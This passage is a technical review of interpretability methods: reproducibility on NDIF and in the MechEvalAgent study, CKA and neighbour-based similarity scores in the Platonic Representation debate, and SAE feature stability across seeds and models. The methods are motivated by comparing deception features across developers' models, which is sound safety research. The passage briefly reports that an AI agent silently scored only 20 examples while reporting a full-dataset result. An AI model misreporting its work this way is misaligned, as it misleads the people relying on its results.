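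Models with different tokenizers can split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, which complicates token-by-token comparison. Tokenizers also affect comparisons of output probabilities. A helper in nnterp tracks the probability of a chosen answer by adding up the probabilities of its possible first tokens. If one tokenizer has a token for "Lyon" and another splits the word into "Lyo" and "n", the helper measures the probability of the whole word in the first model but only of "Lyo" in the second, and other words can also begin with "Lyo".

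Some differences between models are structural. In a mixture-of-experts model, the MLP block consists of several separate networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. `mlps_output[3]` returns their combined output, which doesn't show whether two tokens went through different weights. A neuron in an expert that the router skipped has no activation for that token. Attention heads can differ in structure too. Hugging Face's *Release v5.7.0* added Laguna, a model family from Poolside in which the number of heads can vary from layer to layer. The usual table of head scores, with one row per layer and one column per head, would have gaps.

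The values an interface returns can differ between models because the models compute different things, or because they compute similar things in different units. The interface gives no way to tell which is the case. Researchers can compare models better using quantities that don't depend on arbitrary properties such as the size or axes of the residual stream. Examples are the share of a logit difference that a patch restores and a head's prefix-matching score. Common calls make such scores much easier to compute on many models, but the results are comparable because of how the scores are defined.

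### Sending the experiment to a shared copy

Interfaces help more with reproducibility, especially when researchers also share the running model. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service funded by the US National Science Foundation, keeps open-weight models loaded on a computing cluster. These have included Llama-3.1-405B, according to NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*. Few academic groups could run a model that large themselves. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

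To use NDIF, a researcher adds `remote=True` to an NNsight script. NNsight then sends the intervention graph to the cluster, which runs it alongside the model and returns only the values the researcher asked to save. NDIF keeps one shared instance of each model, so two teams that send the same graph at about the same time use the same weights, numerical precision and library versions without reconstructing each other's setup. The graph is also a file, so a team can publish it with its paper.

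A team that reruns the graph a year later may not get the same environment. The transformers library had reached version 5.22.0 by the end of October 2026, according to Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026), and any server upgrade could bring another change like the one in 4.54. NNsight offers some protection because it can print a table comparing the researcher's package versions with the server's. The server software is also public, and NDIF distributes it as ready-made images with a command that lists the versions of its main components, so a lab could record those versions and later rebuild the same environment on its own machines.

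Small numerical differences can remain even then. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. In 16-bit half precision, the representable numbers just above 2,048 are two apart, so adding 1 to 2,048 twice gives 2,048, while adding the two ones first gives 2,050. Different chips and software can add in different orders, and NDIF runs on two types of GPU, the H200 and the A40.

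Mixture-of-experts models can amplify these errors, because a tiny change in the router's scores may send a token to a different expert. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports a test that compared TransformerLens with the original code on Mixtral, a model of this kind, in half precision. The standard deviation of the absolute error in the logits was about 0.002. That is negligible next to a logit difference of several units, although a few tokens could still have much larger errors. Neither this test nor Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' benchmarks of NDIF, which measured speed, checked whether NDIF agrees numerically with a local run.

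### Rerunning thirty interpretability studies

*The Story is Not the Science* gives some idea of how often interpretability studies fail for reasons like these. Its evaluation system, MechEvalAgent, uses Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to check research by running it. The test set had 30 projects. AI agents produced 20, of which ten replicated published work and ten addressed open questions, and humans wrote the other ten.

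To test reproducibility, an agent in a fresh session received a project's plan and code but not its report, so it could not copy the published numbers. A separate agent then compared the new results with the original ones. MechEvalAgent evaluated each project three times and failed it on a checklist item if any run did. Human experts worked through the same checklists, averaging 2.2 hours per project.

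More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure. Across all the checklists, MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 problems the experts had identified, plus 51 they had missed. Of the reproducibility problems, 55.3% were found only by MechEvalAgent.

A project counted toward the 90% figure if it failed one item in one of three runs. Some items covered blocks of code that duplicated earlier ones or didn't contribute to the project's goal. Such code is untidy but doesn't alter a result, so the figure doesn't mean that 90% of the findings were wrong. It is also a poor estimate for published human research, because AI agents produced two-thirds of the projects. The human experts were three of the paper's authors, and only one of them reviewed each project.

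Many failures came from missing packages, models that would not load, and activations with unexpected shapes in the residual stream or attention heads. Standard calls and load-time checks could prevent many of these. They would not help with one human-written project that lacked the code for two of its reported experiments, or with another whose notebook file was invalid.

A shared access interface would not have helped with the clearest numerical discrepancy. An AI agent had studied how a model predicts acronyms, such as "CEO" after "Chief Executive Officer", and reported a logit correlation of 0.66 for the circuit it found. MechEvalAgent's replication gave 0.72, and the discrepancy appeared in all three evaluations. The original code had scored only the first 20 examples without saying so, while the replication followed the written instructions and used the full dataset. The human reviewer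 had noticed nothing wrong. Both versions could have read the same logits through the same calls and still produced different correlations, because they scored different sets of examples.

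## Whether two models represent the same inputs alike

A researcher can check whether two models represent the same inputs as similar, even when their activations differ in size (768 numbers and 4,096, for example) and can't be subtracted from each other. She runs the same thousand sentences through both models and keeps one vector per sentence from a chosen layer of each, commonly the average over the sentence's tokens. Then she measures how similar the sentences' vectors are to one another within each model. If "The dog barked" lies close to "A puppy howled" and far from "Interest rates rose" in both, the models represent those three sentences alike.

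A researcher can give two models the same thousand sentences and, for each model, make a 1,000-by-1,000 table of the similarities between its representations of every pair of sentences. The researcher can then compare the two tables entry by entry. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) built a widely used score on this idea in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*.

### Two similarity scores

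Their score is centered kernel alignment (CKA). For the linear version, let $X$ be a matrix with one row per input and one column per dimension of the first model's activations, after subtracting each column's average. Let $Y$ be the same for the second model. The two tables of similarities are $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$, and

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}} = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

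where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 when the two tables are proportional, and 0 when no dimension of one model's activations correlates with any dimension of the other's.

Rotating a model's activations or multiplying them all by the same number leaves CKA unchanged, which is useful because a residual stream's axes and overall size are arbitrary. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) recall in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* that CKA could also detect the similarity between corresponding layers of networks trained from different seeds, where several earlier measures failed.

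*Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that stretching some directions more than others changes CKA, so equivalent models need not score high. Suppose two models store the same two unrelated features. One stores both equally strongly, and the other stores the first three times as strongly as the second. Their CKA is $(9+1)/(\sqrt{2}\sqrt{82})$, or about 0.78, even though later layers could easily compensate for the difference.

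The other score is mutual nearest neighbours. For each input $i$, let $N_X(i)$ be the $k$ other inputs closest to it in the first model and $N_Y(i)$ the $k$ closest in the second. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

$$\mathrm{mKNN} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}.$$

If a sentence's ten nearest neighbours in one model include three of its ten nearest in the other, that sentence contributes 0.3. The score depends on which neighbours the models share, not on how far away those neighbours are.

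### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging to "a shared statistical model of reality", even when their training data or objectives differ, or when one trains on images and another on text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave. In this analogy, training data are the shadows on the wall, and models recover the world that casts them.

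"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different models' representations to become more alike. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for only a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and deep networks tend to find simple solutions.

Huh and colleagues compared models using mutual nearest neighbours with $k = 10$. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more of 19 benchmark tasks had more similar neighbourhoods. They then gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models, and compared the neighbours. The better a language model was at predicting text, the better it matched the vision models.

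The highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether this meant strong alignment with noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain. They had first tried CKA and found a very weak trend, even between models of the same kind. Because nobody knew which layers should match, they compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score.

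### How size alone raises a score

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can get higher scores for two reasons unrelated to what they learned.

One is width, the number of entries in an activation. Take two sets of random activations with no relationship. The covariance between a dimension of one and a dimension of the other should be zero, but with a limited number of inputs it comes out slightly positive or negative. CKA squares these covariances before adding them, so they don't cancel. If every dimension has variance 1, each squared covariance is $1/(n-1)$ on average, and the expected total over all pairs of dimensions is

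$$\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1},$$

where $d_x$ and $d_y$ are the two widths and $n$ is the number of inputs.

This calculation, which is not from their paper, shows how large the effect can be. It uses 1,001 inputs and two unrelated Gaussian representations of width 2,048, and divides every matrix product by $n-1 = 1{,}000$, which doesn't affect CKA.

1. The expected numerator is $2{,}048^2/1{,}000 \approx 4{,}194$.
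2. The denominator uses each representation's covariance with itself. Its 2,048 diagonal entries have an expected square of 1.002 each, which adds up to about 2,052. The $2{,}048 \times 2{,}047$ other entries have an expected square of 0.001 each, which adds about 4,192. The total is about 6,244 for each representation, so the product of the two square roots is also about 6,244.
3. CKA is therefore about $4{,}194/6{,}244 \approx 0.67$.

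For two unrelated representations of equal width $d$, CKA computed on $n$ inputs is roughly $d/(n+d)$. With about 1,000 inputs, random noise scores about 0.43 at width 768 and 0.80 at width 4,096, so a plot of CKA against width would seem to show random numbers converging. Using more inputs reduces this effect. With 100,001 inputs, the score at width 2,048 is only 0.02.

Mutual nearest neighbours doesn't have this problem. Each of an input's ten neighbours in one representation has a 10 in 1,000 chance of being among its ten neighbours in the other, so the overlap expected by chance is 0.01 at any width.

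Gaussian noise is close to a worst case, because real activations vary much more along some directions than others. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact expected CKA when a researcher pairs the inputs at random:

$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_X\,\mathrm{PR}_Y}}{n-1}.$$

PR is the participation ratio, an effective number of dimensions. It is about 672 for each representation in the worked example, which again gives a chance score of 0.67. Two real layers of the same width with an effective dimension of 50 would have a chance score of only 0.05. Width is therefore only a rough guide to the baseline, so the researcher has to measure the baseline itself.

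The other reason is depth. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two 48-layer models have 2,304. The highest of 2,304 chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of 144. This effect grows slowly, and the resemblance between neighbouring layers weakens it further. But deeper models are usually wider too, so the effects of depth and width add up.

### Calibrating against shuffled inputs

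Gröger and colleagues' remedy is to measure the chance score directly:

1. Compute the score to be reported, such as the maximum over all pairs of layers.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, so that its activation for one sentence now lines up with the other model's activation for a random sentence. Use the same shuffle at every layer.
3. Recompute the maximum, and repeat with at least 200 shuffles.
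4. Take the 95th percentile of all these scores, including the original one, as the threshold $\tau$.

For a score $s$ with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right).$$

In a made-up example, a pair of narrow models has a similarity score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.44, and a pair of wide models has a score of 0.75 with a threshold of 0.68. The calibrated scores are 0.29 for the narrow pair and 0.22 for the wide pair, so calibration reverses their order.

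They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using Huh and colleagues' images and captions. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for mutual nearest neighbours hardly changed, going from 0.85 to 0.84. CKA's growth with capability therefore largely disappeared, but the similarity itself remained, since every pair still scored above chance on both measures.

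Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks are converging to shared local neighbourhood relationships. They say it refines the Platonic hypothesis rather than refutes it. They also tried a version of CKA that is sensitive to the exact distances between very close points. After calibration, most pairs of models were no more alike on this measure than expected by chance. The models had similar sets of neighbouring inputs, but the distances between those neighbours differed.

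### How local the agreement is

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1%, which is not a very small neighbourhood. In a small collection, a photo of a car and its caption may have the same neighbour because there is only one other car. In a large collection, they may have different neighbours, such as a photo of a car in the same pose and a caption naming the same model of car.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this by enlarging the collection. With $k = 10$, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. When $k$ stayed at 1% of the collection, the overlap was stable. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 on the large collections. Koepke and colleagues accept that vision and language models share coarse categories but see no evidence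 that the models converge on the same representation. They think the neighbourhood agreement that remains after Gröger and colleagues' calibration is part of this coarse overlap.

They also checked whether the original trend continued in language models that beat Llama-3-70B, the strongest in Huh and colleagues' study, on at least one benchmark. Alignment with vision models levelled off as scores on reasoning and knowledge tests increased, but the trend partly continued on two measures closer to text prediction.

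Shi and colleagues agree that, with a fixed $k$, the comparison covers shorter distances as the collection grows, and they attribute at least part of the collapse to this. That is a fair description, but the collapse still counts against the stronger Platonic claim, because two identical representations would have the same neighbours at every distance.

### Whether anything global converges

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, a September 2026 reply by You, Jang and colleagues, accepts the need for calibration but rejects the conclusion that only local structure converges. It argues that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once, because mutual nearest neighbours is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them.

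You et al. used minimum spanning trees to separate the two. A minimum spanning tree connects all $n$ inputs through $n-1$ links with the smallest possible total length. They counted the links that two models' trees shared, without comparing the links' lengths. After calibration, this overlap also generally rose with capability, and across the 204 pairs it had a rank correlation of 0.968 with mutual nearest neighbours.

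You et al. then gave each shared link or neighbour less weight the more the two models disagreed about its length. At a setting where a 10% disagreement cuts the weight to about 0.39, both scores dropped to less than 40% of their original values. Some drop is unavoidable with such weights, so the more informative result is that the trend with capability flattened as the test became stricter. You et al. concluded that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

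The global half of that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Shi and colleagues prove that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In their measurements on vision and language models, these links made up about 88% of those that two trees shared. The "global" score therefore mostly measured nearest-neighbour agreement again, which would explain the correlation of 0.968. The remaining links overlapped more than chance in nearly all pairs, but they could not establish that this overlap grows with model size.

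They also found a problem with the calibration. The threshold for a maximum over layers follows the pair of layers with the highest chance score, which need not be the pair with the most real similarity. If that chance score grows faster with model size than the observed maximum, calibration can remove or reverse a trend:

| Model family | Trend in maximum CKA with size, raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
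| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families when measured at a fixed layer, either the middle or the last. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few to establish a trend. Still, the result gives reason to reconsider global convergence.

Debiased CKA, the correction that Murphy and colleagues studied, should be a useful check because its expected chance score is zero for every pair of layers. Shi and colleagues found that calibration changed its trends by at most 0.06, but Gröger and colleagues found that the correlation for unbiased CKA fell from 0.65 to −0.01. Shi and colleagues measured trends within model families and Gröger and colleagues measured them across all families, which may or may not explain the difference.

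Even the neighbourhood trend depends on how researchers prepare the activations. Huh and colleagues cut off unusually large values before comparing models. When Shi and colleagues did the same, mutual nearest-neighbour scores rose with model size in the BLOOMZ family at mid depth, with a trend of 0.84. When they only scaled the vectors to equal length, the trend reversed to −0.92.

All the groups now accept that vision and language models resemble each other more than would be expected by chance, at least in their coarse neighbourhoods. Gröger and colleagues, You and colleagues, and Shi and colleagues also accept that raw CKA scores need to be compared with a chance baseline. The groups still disagree about whether larger models share more global structure, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on what the models would be converging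 to.

### Using the scores on two developers' models

Most of this dispute is about comparing images with text. Two language models are an easier case, and the evidence for similarity is stronger. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models long descriptions of photographs and ranked pairs of descriptions within each category by similarity. The rankings from different models correlated at 0.94 to 0.98.

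A common access interface makes such comparisons easy, and calibration adds little computation. Gröger and colleagues ran 200 shuffles for linear CKA in 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an old graphics card. Without calibration, a CKA of 0.7 between two large models and 0.5 between two small ones doesn't show that the large models are more alike. Neighbour overlaps from two studies also can't be compared if the studies used different numbers of inputs, values of $k$ or preprocessing. Choosing the layers in advance is also safer than searching for the best match.

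Even with a well-calibrated score, the outside researcher could not tell whether two developers' deception features match. The score depends on the inputs, and descriptions of photographs would probably contain little deception. CKA also gives most weight to the directions along which activations vary most. In one of Koepke and colleagues' comparisons, three directions accounted for 80% of the weight. A feature that is active on only a few inputs could differ completely between the models and barely change the score. She would instead have to compare the features themselves, for example by matching the latents of sparse autoencoders trained on each model.

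## Whether separately trained sparse autoencoders find the same features

When an outside researcher matches the latents of two developers' SAEs, some mismatches can come from SAE training rather than from the models. Training starts from random weights, and a different seed can produce a different dictionary. If the first developer's deception latent has no counterpart in the second developer's dictionary, the second model may lack the feature, or its SAE may have failed to learn it. To judge which is more likely, the researcher first needs to know how closely the latents of two SAEs trained on the same model match.

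### Pairing the latents of two dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their starting weights, using the same activations in the same order. Because both dictionaries describe the same space, a researcher can compare two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. But the order of the latents is arbitrary, so latent 5 in one dictionary may correspond to latent 9,000 in the other.

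The simplest approach pairs each latent with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, but then two latents can end up with the same partner. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. In a made-up example with two latents per dictionary, the cosines are:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

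Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both A1 and A2 with B1. One-to-one matching chooses the pairing with the higher total, which is A1–B2 and A2–B1 (1.65) rather than A1–B1 and A2–B2 (1.20). On real SAEs, the two methods give nearly the same results.

This method gives every latent a partner, even if the match is poor, so the researcher also needs a cutoff. Paulo and Belrose counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in two matchings, one using the encoder's weights and the other the decoder's directions, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both. A match that close is very unlikely to arise by chance. Among 16,384 random directions in a space of 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2's residual stream, the one closest to a given latent would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15.

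### Two seeds on one model

Two SAEs trained from different random seeds on an MLP block in Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents each, shared only 30% of their latents. On the sixth MLP block of Pythia-160M, two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each shared 42%. Comparing more seeds increased the share of matched latents only gradually. With nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight.

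Many of these orphans look meaningful. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model using that description to predict when the latent fires scored 0.87 out of 1. Its partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with it and responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. A single SAE therefore misses interpretable directions that training with another seed would have found.

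Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured stability for each latent separately. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2's residual stream, each with 16,384 latents. These were TopK SAEs, set to keep the 64 largest coefficients. For a latent with direction $e_i$, they computed the share of the other $N = 95$ dictionaries that contained a similar direction:

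$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_j \cos\big(e_i,\, e_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big].$$

The average was about 0.75, but few latents were near it. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and Gerasimov and colleagues call these stable. About 10% reappeared in 5% of the runs or fewer, and they call these unstable. Longer training reduced the unstable share at first, but it levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens.

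The sparsity rule made a large difference:

| SAE type | Latents active per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold per latent) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Paulo and Belrose had also found TopK less stable than ReLU. The ReLU SAE in the table reconstructs the activations less well, which could explain part of its advantage in stability. But when a ReLU SAE with 91 active latents and a TopK SAE with 32 both explained about 86% of the variance, 76% of the ReLU SAE's latents were stable, compared with 62% of the TopK SAE's.

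### Why 75% and 30% don't conflict

An average reappearance rate of 0.75 means that about 75% of the latents in one of these GPT-2 SAEs should have a match in another. This isn't directly comparable to the 30% for Llama because the two figures use different criteria. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, while Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder weights to match, and the encoder and decoder matchings to give the same partner. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both kinds of score, along with the average best cosine.

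The Llama SAEs also had dictionaries eight times as large as the GPT-2 ones and were trained on a much larger model. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell as they added latents. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) uses tiny SAEs that sort the sentences a model writes while reasoning into a few categories. Venhoff and colleagues retrained a 15-latent SAE on a 7-billion-parameter model under five seeds, and 93.3% of the one-to-one pairs, or 14 latents out of 15 on average, had a cosine above 0.7. With so few latents, an SAE can capture only the broadest distinctions in the data, which leaves less room for arbitrary choices.

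Larger dictionaries are sometimes more stable, however. When Gerasimov and colleagues enlarged the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the unstable share rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M but fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2. No single stability figure applies to all SAEs, and a researcher would have to retrain a particular dictionary to find out how stable it is.

Agreement also depends on the type of token. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared two families of SAEs by the number of layers in which a token's latent was causally necessary. The two families agreed to within two layers for 93% of tokens from code and mathematics, but for only 29% of function words, such as "the" and "of".

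### What the unstable latents represent

Losing a latent matters less if the latent had little effect. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random groups of latents from the SAE's reconstruction, then passed the result to the rest of GPT-2. Because unstable latents fire less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones, the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Even so, removing the unstable latents did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions.

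Stable and unstable latents also respond to different things. Among latents with good automatic descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in the descriptions of 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of unstable and 32% of stable ones. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone with 88% accuracy. It is unclear whether a deception latent would be stable, because it would probably be abstract, like many stable latents, but rarely active, like the unstable ones.

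Unstable latents can reflect real structure in a model. If a model stores several features in the same plane, an SAE can cover that plane with many different sets of directions, and the seed may determine which set it learns. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, built from 80 features pointing in general directions and 20 confined to one plane. Latents for the 80 features reappeared in nearly every run, while latents for the other 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time. The SAEs had found the plane but covered it with different directions.

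In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by the unstable latents from one seed fitted those from another seed almost as well as the second dictionary's own directions did. This is stronger evidence than overlap alone, because the subspace has an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768, so some overlap would occur by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that a shared subspace explains every unstable latent. Where it does, a researcher who matches latents one at a time will report a missing feature even though both dictionaries cover the same part of the space.

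Some of the instability is avoidable. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from many runs and built a new dictionary from the ones that recurred most. After brief training, its reconstruction was close to that of an ordinary SAE. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaced the encoder with a separate optimization for each activation. Its dictionaries were 17.6% more consistent across seeds than the average of six SAE designs, and its coefficients were 35.9% more consistent.

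### Matched latents with different effects

Two latents can point in the same direction but fire on different tokens. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) checked for this in DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that process images. Li removed a latent's contribution from the model's activations, separately removed the contribution of its match in an SAE trained with another seed, and compared the two changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

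Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches. He included every latent's best one-to-one match, however poor, so these percentages don't show how many of the pairs above a 0.7 cutoff would pass.

His formula for the same error at the edited layer helps to answer that:

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho.$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between the decoder directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two latents' coefficients across all tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. For any $r$, the error is at least $1 - (c\rho)^2$. If two directions have a cosine of 0.7, the error is at least 0.51, even if the latents fire on exactly the same tokens. An error of 0.25 requires $c\rho$ to be at least 0.87. In Li's experiments, this error at the edited layer predicted whether a pair would pass the output test with at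 most 1.3% mistakes on the first set of test images. By this standard, the usual cutoff of 0.7 is much too low to show that two latents are interchangeable in an experiment.

### From one model to two

Different models' activation spaces don't share axes, so researchers can't use cosine similarity to match latents across models. Instead, they run the same text through both models, record each latent's activation on every token, and pair latents whose activations correlate.

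In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared SAE features in Pythia-160M, a transformer, and Mamba-130M, a state-space model. They trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on every layer of both models. For each Pythia latent, they found the Mamba latent whose activations correlated best with it over a million tokens. They also compared the original Pythia with one trained from a different seed, and compared two sets of SAEs trained on the original Pythia.

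| What changed | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Only the SAEs | 0.81 |
| The model's training seed | 0.76 |
| The architecture | 0.74 |

Most of the shortfall from 1 appears even when only the SAEs are retrained. Replacing the transformer with Mamba lowered the average by only 0.02 compared with retraining the transformer. Without the other two rows, a reader might attribute the whole gap to the architecture. The Mamba comparison had an advantage, however, because Mamba's 24 layers have twice as many latents to choose from as Pythia's 12.

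The best-matched pairs, with correlations close to 1, were mostly latents that fire on a single token, such as a particular word or punctuation mark. Pairs of more complex latents usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8, since two latents for the same theme can respond most strongly to different examples of it. A deception latent would probably score in that range, where two matched latents could represent the same concept or only related topics.

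### Comparing the geometry of matched latents

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether matched latents also have similar relationships to one another. If "king" is close to "queen" in one dictionary, is the same true in the other? Their procedure has five steps:

1. Run the same text through both models, typically 20,000 to 30,000 tokens, and pair each latent in one SAE with the latent in the other that correlates with it best.
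2. Discard pairs that fire mainly on padding, spaces, line breaks or punctuation, pairs with no keyword in common among their five strongest tokens, and cases where several latents have the same partner.
3. Arrange the remaining decoder directions in two matrices, so that each row of one corresponds to the same row of the other.
4. Compare the matrices with two similarity scores, SVCCA and RSA.
5. Pair the latents at random many times and recompute the scores to get a null baseline.

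SVCCA (singular value canonical correlation analysis) reduces each matrix to its main directions, finds the linear combinations of those directions that correlate most strongly between the two matrices, and averages the correlations. RSA (representational similarity analysis) measures the distance between every pair of latents within each dictionary and checks whether the distances rank in a similar order in both. Like CKA, both scores ignore rotations, but here the rows are latents instead of input sentences.

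| Models | Layers | Pairs kept | SVCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1-2B and its instruction-tuned version | 12 and 12 | about 50% | 0.84 |
| Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B | 11 and 21 | 10–30% | 0.70 |
| Llama 3-8B-Instruct and Llama 3.1-8B | 25 and 25 | 7% | 0.30 |

Random pairing gave an SVCCA below 0.01 for both Gemma comparisons. The RSA scores for matched features, 0.25 and 0.195, were much lower than the corresponding SVCCA scores but still far above chance. One likely reason for the gap is that SVCCA tolerates stretching along some directions, while RSA depends on distances.

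Lan and colleagues also compared Pythia-70m with Pythia-160m and Gemma-1-2B with Gemma-2-2B. In both pairs, the middle layers were most alike. Groups of latents for one topic often matched well. In the Pythia models, 24 latents for emotions scored 0.83, against 0.15 for random pairings of the same latents. In the Gemma models, 21 latents for countries scored 0.39 against 0.17, but the difference was not statistically significant.

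These results support Lan and colleagues' claim that some parts of the feature spaces are similar across models. They don't show that two models' features are 70% alike, because the score covers only pairs that passed filters favouring similarity. In a test with two SAEs of the same one-layer model, removing latents that fired on full stops and padding raised the score from 0.73 to 0.94. For one pair of Pythia layers, keeping only one-to-one pairs raised it from 0.03 to 0.35. The random pairings are also an easy baseline to beat, since randomly chosen pairs don't have to share a keyword. Requiring them to share one would make the test harder.

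SAE quality may affect similarity scores as much as the choice of models does. When Lan and colleagues trained two SAEs on Pythia-70m from different seeds, the same layers scored only 0.376 on average, compared with 0.70 for two different Gemma models. They attribute the low score to short training, since they used 100 million tokens and the published Pythia SAEs used 8.2 billion. A score for two different models is therefore hard to interpret without a score for two seeds of the same model, using SAEs of the same quality.

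All the models in the table are closely related, and each pair uses the same tokenizer. The method requires a shared tokenizer because it compares activations token by token. The outside researcher would have to change the first step to apply it to two companies' models with different tokenizers.

### Random networks as a control

Two dictionaries may both contain a latent for the word "Tuesday" because both models processed text containing that word. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested how much an SAE can find in an untrained network. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the weights with random numbers of a similar size, and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. A language model then wrote a description of each latent and used it to predict where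 the latent fired.

In many settings, especially in the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. They were near chance only in a further control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, which removed even the word's identity. However, latents in the random networks tended to fire on one or a few specific tokens at every depth, while those in the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers.

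The evidence from activation matching is weaker because the pairs that Wang and colleagues matched best were single-token latents, which random networks also produce. Lan and colleagues compared a trained Pythia-70m with a randomized one and found very low similarity, with only 1% of pairs surviving the filters. But SAEs trained in the same way kept only 2–4% of pairs even when both models were trained, so the contrast is smaller than the 1% suggests. Comparing two random networks would also help show how many matches come from the text alone.

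Whether SAE latents reappear across seeds distinguishes trained networks from random ones better than how good their descriptions are. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialized GPT-2 and found that the latents had good descriptions, but few reappeared from one seed to the next.

### Are latents the model's own units?

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). Researchers disagree about whether SAE latents come close to this or are just one of several workable ways to divide up the activations.

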